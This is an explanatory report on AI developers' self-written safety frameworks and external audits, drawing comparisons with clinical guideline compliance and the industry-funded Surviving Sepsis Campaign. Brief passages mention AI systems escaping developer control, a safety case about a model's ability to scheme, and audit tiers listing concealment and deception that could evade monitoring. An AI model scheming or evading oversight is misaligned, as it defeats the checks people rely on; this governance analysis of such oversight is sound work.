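# Developer-written safety frameworks subject to external review and audit

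## What a developer-written safety framework is and what outsiders can check

A safety framework is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Most companies that publish one are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The frameworks focus on large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Each company writes and revises the rules it must follow and, unless it invites an outside reviewer, also judges whether it has followed them.

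Several older fields work in much the same way. Medical societies write their members' treatment guidelines, chemical manufacturers have written codes for their own plants, and nuclear operators inspect one another through their own associations. Outsiders serve as auditors, reviewers or critics, with very different rights of access. In AI, there is only a short record from which to judge whether self-written rules change what people do and how much outsiders add, because the first framework dates from September 2023.

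### What a framework contains

The fullest comparison of these frameworks is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models. It covers the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. In a typical framework, the company first identifies plausible ways a model could lead to severe harm. For each one, it sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards, and describes how it will test how close a model is to that level. Some safeguards protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who steals them can run the model without any filter. Others limit what ordinary users can get from the model. The company also says when it would hold back a release or stop development, who decides, and how it will revise the framework.

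All twelve companies' frameworks describe safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the text. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when the company would halt a release, eight say when it would halt development, and only seven promise tests that draw out a model's full ability. METR counts whether an element is present, not how firmly it binds the company. Meta and xAI both count as having thresholds, but Meta writes that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk, while xAI describes thresholds that it "may utilize".

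### One model's path through a framework

Take an invented developer, Larkfield, and an invented model, Heron. The rules below borrow from real frameworks; the results are made up.

One threat that Larkfield's framework covers is a person with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a biological weapon but doesn't know how. A model crosses the company's threshold if it "significantly" helps such a person to make or obtain the weapon and use it. The wording is close to that of a threshold Anthropic used in 2025. Larkfield has promised a full round of tests whenever a new model has used at least four times the effective computing power of the last one tested, or when six months of improvements have accumulated. Heron used five times as much, so Larkfield begins the tests.

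The testers use a copy of Heron that has had little training to refuse, because a thief or a clever user might bypass the refusals anyway. They give it tools and try to get its best performance. After running some automated question sets, they hold a trial in which one group of novices plans laboratory work with Heron's help and another group does so with only the internet. Suppose the Heron group gets 55% of the steps right and the internet-only group gets 35%.

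Twenty points on a planning exercise are not enough to establish whether Heron has crossed the threshold, because the threshold depends on the word "significantly", and someone at Larkfield has to decide what that word covers. Suppose the company reads the word cautiously and treats the threshold as crossed.

Larkfield must now put the safeguards in place. Security staff reduce the number of people and machines with access to the weights. Engineers add filters to Heron that block dangerous questions about pathogens, and Larkfield hires testers to break them. The testers find a method that works, the engineers block it, and the testers try again. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the developers' industry body, describes the same two stages, in which internal teams assess capability and then assess whether the safeguards work well enough.

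In the last step, the chief executive and a designated safety officer read the reports and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Larkfield's rules would have required it to restrict the release if the filters had kept failing, and to pause further development if the weights had stayed insecure. (G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, makes the same distinction.) The two officers approve the release, the board receives the papers, and Larkfield publishes the model with a system card, which reports the model's test results and safeguards.

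A reader with the framework and the system card can see that Larkfield ran a trial and what it concluded, but not whether an earlier trial had a worse result, whether the safety officer objected, or whether the sales team had set the release date before the attackers finished their work.

### Where the frameworks came from and why companies write them

METR proposed the idea in 2023, Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, and OpenAI followed within the year with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind also had one before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). At that summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies would each publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they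 could not keep its risks below their thresholds, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

The pledge was weaker on external involvement. In the text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, companies commit to explaining "how, if at all" external actors help assess the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company could therefore meet the commitment by stating that no external actors are involved. A late-2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a published framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

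Developers have real reasons to write their own frameworks. Their staff know the systems and how they were built, a point the Frontier Model Forum makes when it says that outside assessment can complement internal work but not replace it. Developers also have the model months before anyone else, including the version without refusals that the most informative tests need. And the subject changes faster than legislation does. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 onwards. A company can use this speed to correct a bad rule within a month, but also to loosen an inconvenient one.

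The critics worry more about developers' incentives than their honesty. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, object to companies "checking their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries. A frontier developer competes on capability and speed while also deciding when its own product is too dangerous to sell, and its safety teams come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. Larkfield's safety officer may sincerely believe that twenty points is not significant help, but she also knows what a month's delay would cost. Several of these critics work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and so stand to gain from a market in audits. Their argument about incentives doesn't depend on that interest, but readers should know about it when weighing their recommendations on how much auditing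 to buy.

### Four kinds of outside check

"External review" of a safety framework can cover at least four different questions, and a good answer to one gives little information about the others.

An adequacy review assesses whether the standard, if followed, would be good enough. A reviewer can do much of this from the published text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives percentage scores against weighted criteria. One developer scores 25% on whether a board committee oversees all decisions involving risk, because its board plays a role but has no designated risk committee. Deciding what counts as good enough is harder. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises discussions whose participants found that companies cover similar dangers but set their thresholds differently, since nobody is sure how to model the risks.

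A compliance review checks whether the company follows its standard without judging the standard itself, so Larkfield could pass with weak rules or fail with strong ones. Reviewers start with the published text, but the evidence of compliance is in test logs, emails and what staff remember.

Verification is narrower still, because an outsider checks whether one particular claim is true. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to do this. Assessors can rerun the developer's tests, check whether a test measures what it should (for instance, whether a contest in breaking into practice computers measures real offensive skill or a talent for puzzles), or check the reasoning that leads from the results to the claim of safety. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is an example of the third. It examines a published safety case, a structured argument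 with evidence that a system is safe enough, in which Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. The reviewers applied an established method for examining such arguments and had only limited engagement with the company, which makes it easier to find flaws in the logic than errors in the data.

Brundage and colleagues include serious incidents among the events that should trigger a review of whether the controls were in place and the decisions sound. After an incident, investigators can ask much more specific questions because they have a concrete event to reconstruct. But the harm may already have happened, and the investigation depends on the logs that the company kept and is willing to hand over.

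An audit checks practices or claims against a stated standard, using evidence that is not public. It can cover compliance or verification.

### GovAI's proposal for compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for compliance reviews. It comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and its collaborators. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews, but nobody had written down how to do one.

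The authors expect external review to have three benefits. First, companies would probably follow their frameworks more closely, because people work more carefully when they expect an audit and sometimes tell a reviewer what they have not told their managers. Studies of auditing in other fields make this effect plausible for AI but don't show how large it would be. Second, outsiders would have better grounds for trust. This matters as much for competitors as for the public, because some developers define acceptable risk partly by what rivals have already released, so proof that a rival is following its rules could ease the pressure to cut corners. Third, boards and employees would learn things about their own company that they can't easily see.

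Against this, Homewood and colleagues set five difficulties:

- Reviewers can leak or misuse secrets. The authors cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties brought about at public firms between 2000 and 2020.
- Reviews cost fees and, perhaps more, the time of senior staff and lawyers. Small companies would feel this most.
- A reviewer may reach the wrong answer. One who wants to keep a large client, or who sells it other services, has a reason to be generous.
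- Vague commitments are hard to check. Larkfield's "significantly" is this problem in one word.
- Employees may keep quiet, out of fear for their jobs, worry about confidentiality agreements, or a wish not to delay a release from which they will profit.

To make commitments less vague, the paper suggests turning each one into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. For example, a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release might become a requirement for two named monitors, a quarterly review of the threats and a meeting after each launch. This makes commitments much easier to check, but it also adds another layer of self-written rules, since the company or a firm it hires would write the controls before the review.

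No organisation is perfectly suited to be the reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms know how to test compliance and protect confidential information but know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, understand frontier AI but have little expertise in compliance testing or confidentiality. The authors lean towards joint teams drawn from both groups.

They then outline review packages of different strength. In the minimalist package, an accounting firm reads high-level material such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company publicly acknowledges the review but doesn't delay any action until it gets the result. Larkfield could fail such a review and still release Heron immediately. In the comprehensive package, accountants and subject experts interview staff and examine logs and models every twelve months. The company publishes a summary and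 delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. The strictest option they consider, which this package doesn't include, is to delay until the company complies in every area. Because the scheme is voluntary, the company also chooses the package.

### How much confidence an audit can give

An auditor's report of no problems means little unless readers know what the auditor could examine. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for this, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

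| Level | Typical length | What auditors may see | What they can catch | What may still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through a programming interface, with filters on or off; written statements; a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
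| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the inner workings of key systems; full safety cases; decision and computing records; staff in several departments | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; training data; relevant internal messages; any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
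| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computing; hardware; sites, through unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

The important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1 the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and the most they could report about Heron is that they found no evidence of a given ability in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2 they could repeat some of Larkfield's own tests, read the release decision and confirm that the company followed its procedure. A compliance review therefore needs something like AAL-2 access, at least to the parts of the company it covers.

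Wider access also guards against what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor assesses one part of a system correctly and mistakes it for the whole. The version of Heron that customers use might be well protected while Larkfield's engineers run an unfiltered copy with access to the company's own code. An audit of the public product would be accurate but miss the greater danger.

In January 2026 the authors judged that current practice reached AAL-1 at best. They recommended that level as the floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for now. They estimate, with high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000–$600,000 and that the highest level would cost several million dollars a year. Companies that spend billions on computing would probably find it harder to grant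 access than to pay these amounts. Higher levels also require more independence. Auditors must disclose their conflicts of interest at AAL-1, and from AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must fund the audit.

### Two older ideas about self-written rules

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described rules of this kind in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), long before AI companies wrote any. Under the scheme, which they called enforced self-regulation, each firm uses its knowledge of its own business to write its rules. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back. The firm's own compliance staff do most of the day-to-day policing, and the state can punish a breach of the approved rules as it would a breach of law. Firms may write rules they can easily live with, and the agency may lack the expertise to object.

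Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) describes an approach in which the regulator requires a firm to study its own hazards, plan for them and act on the plan, rather than telling it which equipment to use or limiting the harm it may cause. Food safety law works this way in many places, requiring processors to find the points where contamination could get in and show how they control them. The approach suits industries in which firms differ widely and the regulator can't easily measure the result. Frontier AI looks like such an industry, since a catastrophe can't be measured before it happens. The weakness of the approach is that a firm can write an impressive plan without changing how it operates.

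A purely voluntary safety framework resembles both schemes, but without the state's involvement. The developer does the planning and writes the rules, but no agency has approved them, and no court will punish a breach unless a statute such as California's Senate Bill 53 requires the developer to follow them. How far anyone can rely on such an arrangement depends largely on four questions.

1. Who writes the standard, and who can change it?
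2. What may the outsider see: the published text, selected documents, or the people and systems themselves?
3. Who chooses the outsider, and who pays?
4. What follows from a bad finding: a private letter, public embarrassment, a delayed release, or a penalty?

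## Clinical guidelines and what changes doctors' practice

Clinical practice guidelines are recommendations for treating patients, usually written by a medical society or a public body. Researchers have run hundreds of randomised trials on how to get doctors to follow such recommendations. Few other professions or industries that write their own rules have comparable evidence. Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews in AI to make people follow rules more closely because someone is checking, and the trials allow a rough estimate of the size of that effect in medicine.

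### The Ontario caesarean guideline

In June 1986 a Canadian consensus conference issued a statement calling for fewer caesareans, and several professional organisations later endorsed it. Hannah, Domnick Pierre and colleagues (1991) studied how Ontario obstetricians responded, and describe the statement as the main source of pressure on them to change. The study concerned women with a breech baby and women who had already had one caesarean. Many obstetricians more or less routinely performed another caesarean on women in the second group.

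In a study published in 1989, Jonathan Lomas and colleagues, working on the same research programme, surveyed Ontario's hospitals and obstetricians before and after the statement came out. The guideline had done well by the usual measures. Of the obstetricians, 87% to 94% knew of it and 82.5% to 85% agreed with it. A third of hospitals and obstetricians said they had changed their practice because of it. Obstetricians also reported operating on 61.1% of women with a previous caesarean, down from 72.2% before the statement.

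Lomas and colleagues then checked these answers against hospital discharge records. The real caesarean rates were 15% to 49% higher than the rates the obstetricians had reported, and the long rise in caesareans had slowed only slightly. The obstetricians may not have been lying. They got only 67% of the answers right when tested on the guideline's recommendations, so they may also have misjudged how often they followed them.

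Most of the obstetricians held views in line with the guideline before it was written, so there was little left to persuade them of. Lomas and colleagues concluded that a guideline may lead doctors to consider changing their practice, but that practice is unlikely to change quickly without added incentives or fewer disincentives. They thought the incentives should work locally.

Their next study, from 1991, was a randomised trial of two local methods for promoting a guideline that encouraged women with a previous caesarean to attempt labour. It involved 76 doctors in 16 community hospitals. One group received audit and feedback, in which reviewers measured the doctors' practice from patients' charts and showed them the results. Another group learned about the guideline from a local opinion leader, a colleague whom the doctors themselves had identified as influential. A third group received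 neither. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines opinion leaders as people whom others see as credible and trustworthy, and who spread good evidence through, for instance, informal one-to-one teaching.

The researchers audited the charts of all 3,552 cases. After two years, the doctors who had received audit and feedback were no different from the control group. Among the doctors whom an opinion leader had taught, the rate of attempted labour was 46% higher than in the control group and the rate of vaginal birth 85% higher. These increases are relative, so if 20 of every 100 women in the control group had attempted labour, about 29 would have in the opinion-leader group. The overall caesarean rate fell only in the opinion-leader group, and women there went home sooner. The researchers found no harm to patients from either method.

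Sixteen hospitals is a small sample, and opinion leaders have not always worked as well in other trials. Six of the first seven trials that measured their effect on professional practice found some improvement, but in only two was it both statistically significant and clinically important. Soumerai, McLaughlin and Gurwitz (1998) combined opinion leaders with feedback in the treatment of heart attacks. Doctors took up aspirin and beta-blockers faster, but they did not give more of the elderly patients clot-dissolving drugs, which are effective but riskier. Opinion leaders seem to be better at speeding up easy changes than at getting doctors to make frightening ones.

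### How often patients receive recommended care

The Ontario research covered one operation in one province. *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003) was much broader. The researchers telephoned adults in twelve American metropolitan areas, asked for written consent to copy their medical records for the previous two years, and compared the recorded care with 439 indicators covering 30 conditions and preventive care.

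The medical profession had a large part in setting the standard. Staff physicians at RAND, the research organisation that ran the study, drew the indicators from national guidelines and the medical literature. Four panels of nine experts nominated by the specialty societies then rated each indicator's validity from 1 to 9, and RAND kept those with a median rating of at least 7. Patients, not doctors, decided whether the researchers could see the records, and a charity, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, supported the work. Twenty trained nurses read the charts, spending about 50 minutes on each.

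The 6,712 patients received 54.9% of the care that the indicators recommended. The figure was almost the same for preventive, acute and chronic care, but it ranged from 78.7% for cataracts to 10.5% for alcohol dependence. Doctors carried out 68.6% of the recommended steps that involved medication, but only 18.3% of those that involved counselling or education. Failures to give recommended care (46.3%) were far more common than care that was unnecessary and potentially harmful (11.3%). For example, only 45% of heart-attack patients received beta-blockers, although trials had shown that the drugs reduce deaths.

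The number is approximate. Only 37% of the eligible adults were included in the analysis, and doctors don't write down everything they do. Among elderly patients, 15% had a flu vaccination noted in a chart but 85% said they had received one, so the team used patients' reports to adjust some of the scores. McGlynn and colleagues estimate that another way of collecting the data might have raised the scores by as much as 10 percentage points. Earl Steinberg of Johns Hopkins University, in an editorial response quoted in The Gray Sheet's *NEJM quality of care*, warned against reading the result as a 50-50 chance of adequate care for any particular condition. A study of this design also can't measure what guidelines achieve, because nobody knows what the same doctors would have done without them. But even a score of 65% would mean that patients missed about a third of the care that experts from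 their doctors' own specialties considered valid.

### Why doctors do not follow guidelines

In *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?*, Cabana, Rand and colleagues (1999) reviewed 76 articles, which included 120 surveys of doctors. They sorted the obstacles to following guidelines into seven kinds. Two concern what doctors know, four concern their attitudes, and one covers external obstacles.

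| Obstacle | What it means | How often at least 10% of doctors reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The doctor doesn't know the guideline exists | 36 of 46 surveys |
| Familiarity | The doctor knows it exists but not what it recommends | 28 of 31 surveys |
| Agreement | The doctor thinks, for example, that the benefit isn't worth the risk or cost | 29 of 47 questions about specific guidelines |
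| Self-efficacy | The doctor doubts that he or she can do what the guideline asks | 15 of 19 surveys |
| Outcome expectancy | The doctor doubts that doing it will help | 7 of 8 surveys |
| Inertia | Habit and routine are stronger than the wish to change | 14 of 14 surveys |
| External barriers | Time, staff, equipment, payment or the patient's wishes stand in the way | 11 of 17 questions about lack of time |

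Ten per cent is a low threshold, and the surveys record what doctors believe holds them back, which may differ from what actually does. Seventy of the 120 surveys also asked about only one kind of obstacle, so a researcher who suspected that doctors lacked knowledge would find a lack of knowledge and recommend educational material.

Still, the list helps to explain what happened in Ontario. Nearly all the obstetricians there knew of the guideline and most agreed with it, but many were unfamiliar with its contents, and some of the remaining obstacles were outside their control. Cabana and colleagues give the example of a hospital without an anaesthetist available around the clock. An obstetrician there may find it hard to follow a guideline on reducing planned caesareans, and neither a clearer text nor a report on the obstetrician's own figures would fix the staffing.

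Doctors object more readily to guidelines in general than to any particular guideline. When asked about guidelines in general, they often called them "cookbook" medicine or a threat to their autonomy. In the three surveys that asked about distrust of a specific guideline's authors, fewer than 10% of doctors gave it as a reason for disagreeing with the guideline. However, *Conflict of Interest Policies for Organizations* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2012) later found that only 17 of 37 major guideline producers had a public policy on conflicts of interest, which are secondary interests, often money, that may bias a professional judgement.

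Doubt about outcomes is perhaps the most interesting obstacle, because a sensible doctor can come to it from experience. Cabana and colleagues cite evidence that a doctor's advice to stop smoking may raise the proportion of patients who quit from 3% to 5%. That is an enormous benefit across a whole population, but a doctor who advises fifty smokers will see only one more quit than would have anyway, and can't tell which one.

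### How audit and feedback works

Audit and feedback is the most heavily tested remedy for these failures. Someone chooses a practice, such as prescribing an antibiotic only when the guideline recommends it, and uses patient records from a set period to work out how often each doctor met the standard. They compare this figure with a target or with other doctors' results. The doctor then receives the comparison on paper, in conversation or on a dashboard, sometimes with a plan for improvement. It may come from a researcher, a supervisor, a colleague or someone from the doctor's employer or professional body. The method itself does not involve penalizing doctors or publishing their results.

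Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues (2012), in *Audit and feedback*, give the usual explanation of why feedback might work. Doctors want to give good care but are poor judges of their own performance, so many don't know that they are falling short. Seeing their measured results corrects the mistake. Feedback may also change their idea of what is normal among their colleagues, or direct their attention to a few specific tasks. The Ontario surveys fit the first part of this explanation well, since the obstetricians' own figures were far from the hospital records. The explanation also suggests that feedback should fail with doctors who already know they fall short and can't do anything about it.

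### What the trials found

The 2012 article is one edition of a review that Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the results of medical trials, has updated several times. It included 140 randomised trials. After excluding those at high risk of bias, Ivers and colleagues found that audit and feedback raised the share of cases in which clinicians followed recommended practice by a median of 4.3 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 0.5 to 16 points. There was much less evidence on patients' health. In six trials that recorded whether a health outcome occurred, the median change was close to zero.

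The March 2025 edition of *Audit and feedback*, by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, covers 292 trials, more than twice as many as the previous edition. Of these, 177 compared audit and feedback with no such programme on practices that a clinician either carried out or didn't. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6. The average improvement, with larger trials given more weight, was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate, and 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias.

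The two medians don't show that audit and feedback became less effective between 2012 and 2025, because the two reviews used different methods. The 2012 team weighted its median by the number of professionals in each trial and left out trials at high risk of bias. It also included trials of programmes with several parts only if audit and feedback was the core of at least one programme, while the later team accepted trials in which it was any part. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* recalculated the effect in the older set of trials as each new trial appeared and found that it hardly changed after 2003, when 30 trials had reported.

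The harder question is why some programmes achieve a great deal and others nothing. Both editions found larger effects when performance was poor to begin with and when feedback came with a plan of action. In the 2012 edition it also helped if a supervisor or colleague delivered the feedback, if it came both in writing and in speech, and if it included explicit targets. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, the current version of the review, adds several more features:

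- The figures describe the individual doctor's practice, not that of a team or organisation.
- They compare the doctor with top performers or a benchmark. Comparison with the average of all colleagues had no significant effect.
- A respected local colleague who already knows the doctor takes part.
- The doctor can discuss the results and gets help in acting on them.

The local colleague closely resembles the opinion leader in the Ontario trial, who succeeded where charts alone had failed. But most of these findings come from comparing different trials, and trials that differ in one feature usually differ in others. In the 2012 edition, feedback seemed to work better when doctors received it more than once, but in the later edition repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which the team had not expected. Perhaps researchers repeat feedback when a problem is hard to fix. The evidence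 is better for comparing doctors with their peers and for pointing them to the most important cases, because some trials tested those features in direct comparisons.

How much doctors change also depends on which practice is targeted. *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* pools 56 trials and reports an 11% relative fall in the volume of antibiotics and a 23% fall in unnecessary courses. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* covers low-value care more widely and reports, with low certainty, that the odds of a doctor providing it fell by about 18%. It estimates that a new programme might do anything from roughly halving those odds to raising them by 40%.

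### The average effect on a thousand patients

Suppose a thousand patients each need one recommended treatment, and their doctors provide it 55% of the time, about the rate McGlynn and colleagues found. Without any programme, 550 patients receive the treatment and 450 do not. The table applies the results of the 2025 edition to these patients.

| Result of the programme | Extra patients treated | Total treated | Still untreated |
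|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of results were this poor or worse (0.0 points) | 0 | 550 | 450 |
| Median (2.7 points) | 27 | 577 | 423 |
| Weighted average (6.2 points) | 62 | 612 | 388 |
| A quarter of results were this good or better (8.6 points) | 86 | 636 | 364 |

On the weighted average, the doctors treat one more patient for every sixteen who need treatment. The confidence interval, 41 to 82 extra patients per 1,000, covers only the uncertainty in that average. A particular hospital could easily see no improvement.

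The benefit to the 62 extra patients depends on the treatment. If it is an effective vaccine or drug, several of them may avoid a serious illness. If it is advice to stop smoking, the figures that Cabana and colleagues cite imply that about one of the 62 will quit because of it. Audits are still clearly worthwhile for a health service that treats millions of people, since measuring and reporting cost little compared with most treatments. But at the average effect, 388 of the original 450 patients still don't get the treatment, so the audit closes only a small part of the gap.

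These results also come from fairly favourable conditions. The clinicians mostly had no reason to hide their records from the auditor and little to lose from a bad result. Having little to lose may have made them more open, but it may also have given them less reason to change.

### The Harvard anaesthesia standards

One set of rules from the same period seems to have fared much better. In the mid-1980s the nine teaching hospitals of Harvard Medical School's anaesthesia department shared a malpractice insurer, the Controlled Risk Insurance Company. Anaesthetists were about 3% of the doctors it covered but accounted for about 12% of its payouts. A committee of Harvard anaesthetists reviewed the insurer's files on past accidents and wrote minimum standards for monitoring patients during operations. The hospitals put the standards into effect in 1985, and John Eichhorn and colleagues published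 them in 1986.

The standards were short and, unlike most guidelines, mandatory. An anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and keep a continuous trace of the heart's electrical activity. If the patient was on a ventilator, one alarm had to sound when the tube came loose and another when the oxygen ran low. Much of this was already good practice. In October 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards for the whole country. Decades later, New York also made guidelines mandatory when it required hospitals to adopt and follow protocols for sepsis.

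Several of the obstacles in Cabana and colleagues' list hardly apply to rules like these. The rule that an anaesthetist must stay in the room is unambiguous. A disconnection alarm, once installed, works whether or not anyone remembers the guideline. Breaches are easy to spot, because other staff are in the room and a missed blood pressure reading leaves a gap in the anaesthetic chart. The hospitals also had a financial reason to care, because they shared the insurer that paid for the accidents. In Ontario, by contrast, an obstetrician who performed an extra caesarean did not break a rule or trigger a malpractice payment.

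In 1989 Eichhorn counted the serious accidents that anaesthesia alone had caused among relatively healthy patients at these hospitals since 1976. There were 11 in about a million anaesthetics, and five of the patients died. Ten happened in the 757,000 anaesthetics given before the standards and one in the 244,000 given afterwards, so the rate fell by more than two-thirds, from one in 75,700 to one in 244,000.

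Those numbers are far too small to be strong evidence that the standards reduced accidents. The later period contained about 24% of the anaesthetics. If the standards had made no difference and the 11 accidents had fallen at random among all the anaesthetics, the chance of no more than one falling in the later period would be 0.756¹¹ + 11 × 0.244 × 0.756¹⁰, or about 21%. One more accident after 1985 would have brought the later rate to one in 122,000, and the improvement would have looked much smaller.

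There are other problems besides chance. Hospitals tend to write new rules after a bad run, and bad runs often end by themselves. Malpractice claims can take years to arrive, so the most recent years may look safer than they were. Eichhorn had helped write the standards he was evaluating, and the count depended on someone's judgment of which accidents anaesthesia alone had caused. Above all, anaesthesia was changing in other ways. Hospitals were buying pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and measure the oxygen in the blood, and the original Harvard standards did not require them.

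The heart-attack trial by Soumerai and colleagues shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. Doctors in the hospitals with opinion leaders cut their preventive use of lidocaine, a drug that was going out of favour, by about half, but so did doctors in the comparison group. Without that group, the opinion leaders would have seemed very effective.

The Harvard standards may well have saved lives. The most common cause of the accidents Eichhorn studied was that nobody had noticed the patient was not getting enough air, and an alarm that sounds when a breathing tube comes loose could prevent such accidents. A convincing estimate of the number of lives saved would have required a comparison with similar hospitals that carried on without the standards, but these became increasingly hard to find after the national society adopted its own version in October 1986.

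## Commercial interests and outside review in the writing of clinical guidelines

Persuading doctors to follow a guideline helps patients only if the guideline is right. Many guidelines recommend or reject commercial products, so the sellers have a reason to care about the wording. The experts who know a drug well enough to judge it often work as consultants for its maker. Writing a guideline is also expensive, and a medical society that can't find public money may find a company willing to fund it.

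### The Surviving Sepsis Campaign and Xigris

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. In 2001 a trial called PROWESS reported that a new Eli Lilly drug, Xigris (generic name drotrecogin alfa), reduced deaths within 28 days by 6.1 percentage points. According to *Drotrecogin alfa (activated)*, critics objected that the investigators had changed the protocol partway through and stopped the trial early, and that the drug seemed to cause serious bleeding. An advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration split 10 to 10. The agency approved the drug anyway, but only for patients at high risk of death.

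Lilly's sepsis drug Xigris cost $6,800 per treatment, according to the Sun Journal, and sold far less than the company had hoped. In *Surviving sepsis*, Eichacker, Natanson and Danner (2006), three doctors at the US National Institutes of Health, argued that Lilly had turned a treatment guideline into part of its marketing. A blog post, *The Latest Stealth Marketing Story* (2006), reproduces much of their article. They wrote that after the disappointing sales, Lilly hired a public relations firm in 2002, which planned to promote the drug to doctors and the trade press and to spread word that hospitals were rationing it. Lilly gave $1.8 million to a task force on the ethics of rationing. The last part of the plan was the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which would raise awareness of sepsis and build support for treatment guidelines.

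Two societies of intensive-care doctors and the International Sepsis Forum ran the campaign, which aimed to cut deaths from severe sepsis by 25% in five years, according to The Hospitalist's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*. But Lilly provided more than 90% of the money for the first two phases, and many participants had financial or other ties to the company.

The guidelines came out in March 2004 and gave Xigris a grade of B, while antibiotics and fluids got D or E. This result required no falsification, because the grades depended largely on whether a treatment had been tested in randomised trials, and no ethics committee would let researchers withhold antibiotics from half the patients in a sepsis trial. A new drug whose maker can pay for a large trial will do better on such a scale than an old treatment that doctors already consider essential.

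The omissions are harder to excuse. Two later trials, one of them in children, had stopped early because they were unlikely to show a benefit, and both confirmed the risk of bleeding. A supplement published eight months after the guidelines didn't mention the adult trial. The campaign then put Xigris into a "bundle", a short list of treatments that hospitals should give together and can be judged on. It also lobbied state governments to adopt the bundles. Eichacker and Natanson (2008) point out in *Medical Guidelines and Performance Measures* that such measures can become a basis for paying hospitals, which would have established the sponsor's product in practice much more firmly than any advertisement could.

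Some outsiders objected early. *Lilly Promoted Drug Under False Pretenses* (KPBS, 2006) reports that at least 11 medical groups endorsed the guidelines, but the Infectious Diseases Society of America did not. The society could only withhold its endorsement, and few readers would have noticed. The writer of an invited editorial on the guidelines said the journal that had published them removed his mention of the refusal.

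In a statement quoted by the trade magazine MM&M, Lilly replied to the 2006 article that it had no role in the content "beyond funding the initiative". *Perspectives on industry and sepsis* (2007) summarises a defence of the campaign by Charles Durbin, a doctor, who said the work had needed more money than public sources would provide. In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2023), the campaign's leaders, Dellinger, Rhodes and colleagues, maintain that the grants were unrestricted and that safeguards kept the funders away from decisions on recommendations. They acknowledge that the criticism led the campaign to stop taking industry money. The professional societies and a charitable foundation paid instead, and the International Sepsis Forum, which still accepted industry funds, gave up its role in running the campaign. The next edition of the guidelines, in 2008, had no industry funding but still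 suggested Xigris for some patients at high risk of death, though in weaker terms.

Xigris stayed on the market until another trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, tested it in 1,696 patients. The FDA (2011) reported that 26.4% of those who received the drug died within 28 days, against 24.2% of those who received a placebo. The relative risk of death was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.28, so the drug might have reduced deaths by up to 8%, made no difference, or done some harm. The interval excludes the 19% reduction found in the original trial. Lilly withdrew Xigris worldwide on 25 October 2011. The trial took place because the European Medicines Agency had asked for it, according to *The Emperor Has No Clothes?*, a review of sepsis research.

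The drug's failure doesn't prove that Lilly's money changed the recommendation. Half the FDA's advisers had voted to approve Xigris based on the same original trial, and a committee with no ties to Lilly might have recommended it too. Eichacker was not a neutral observer either, because he was one of the advisers who had voted against approval. The case for commercial influence rests more on how hard the campaign promoted the drug, and on the bad news it left out, than on the recommendation's grade.

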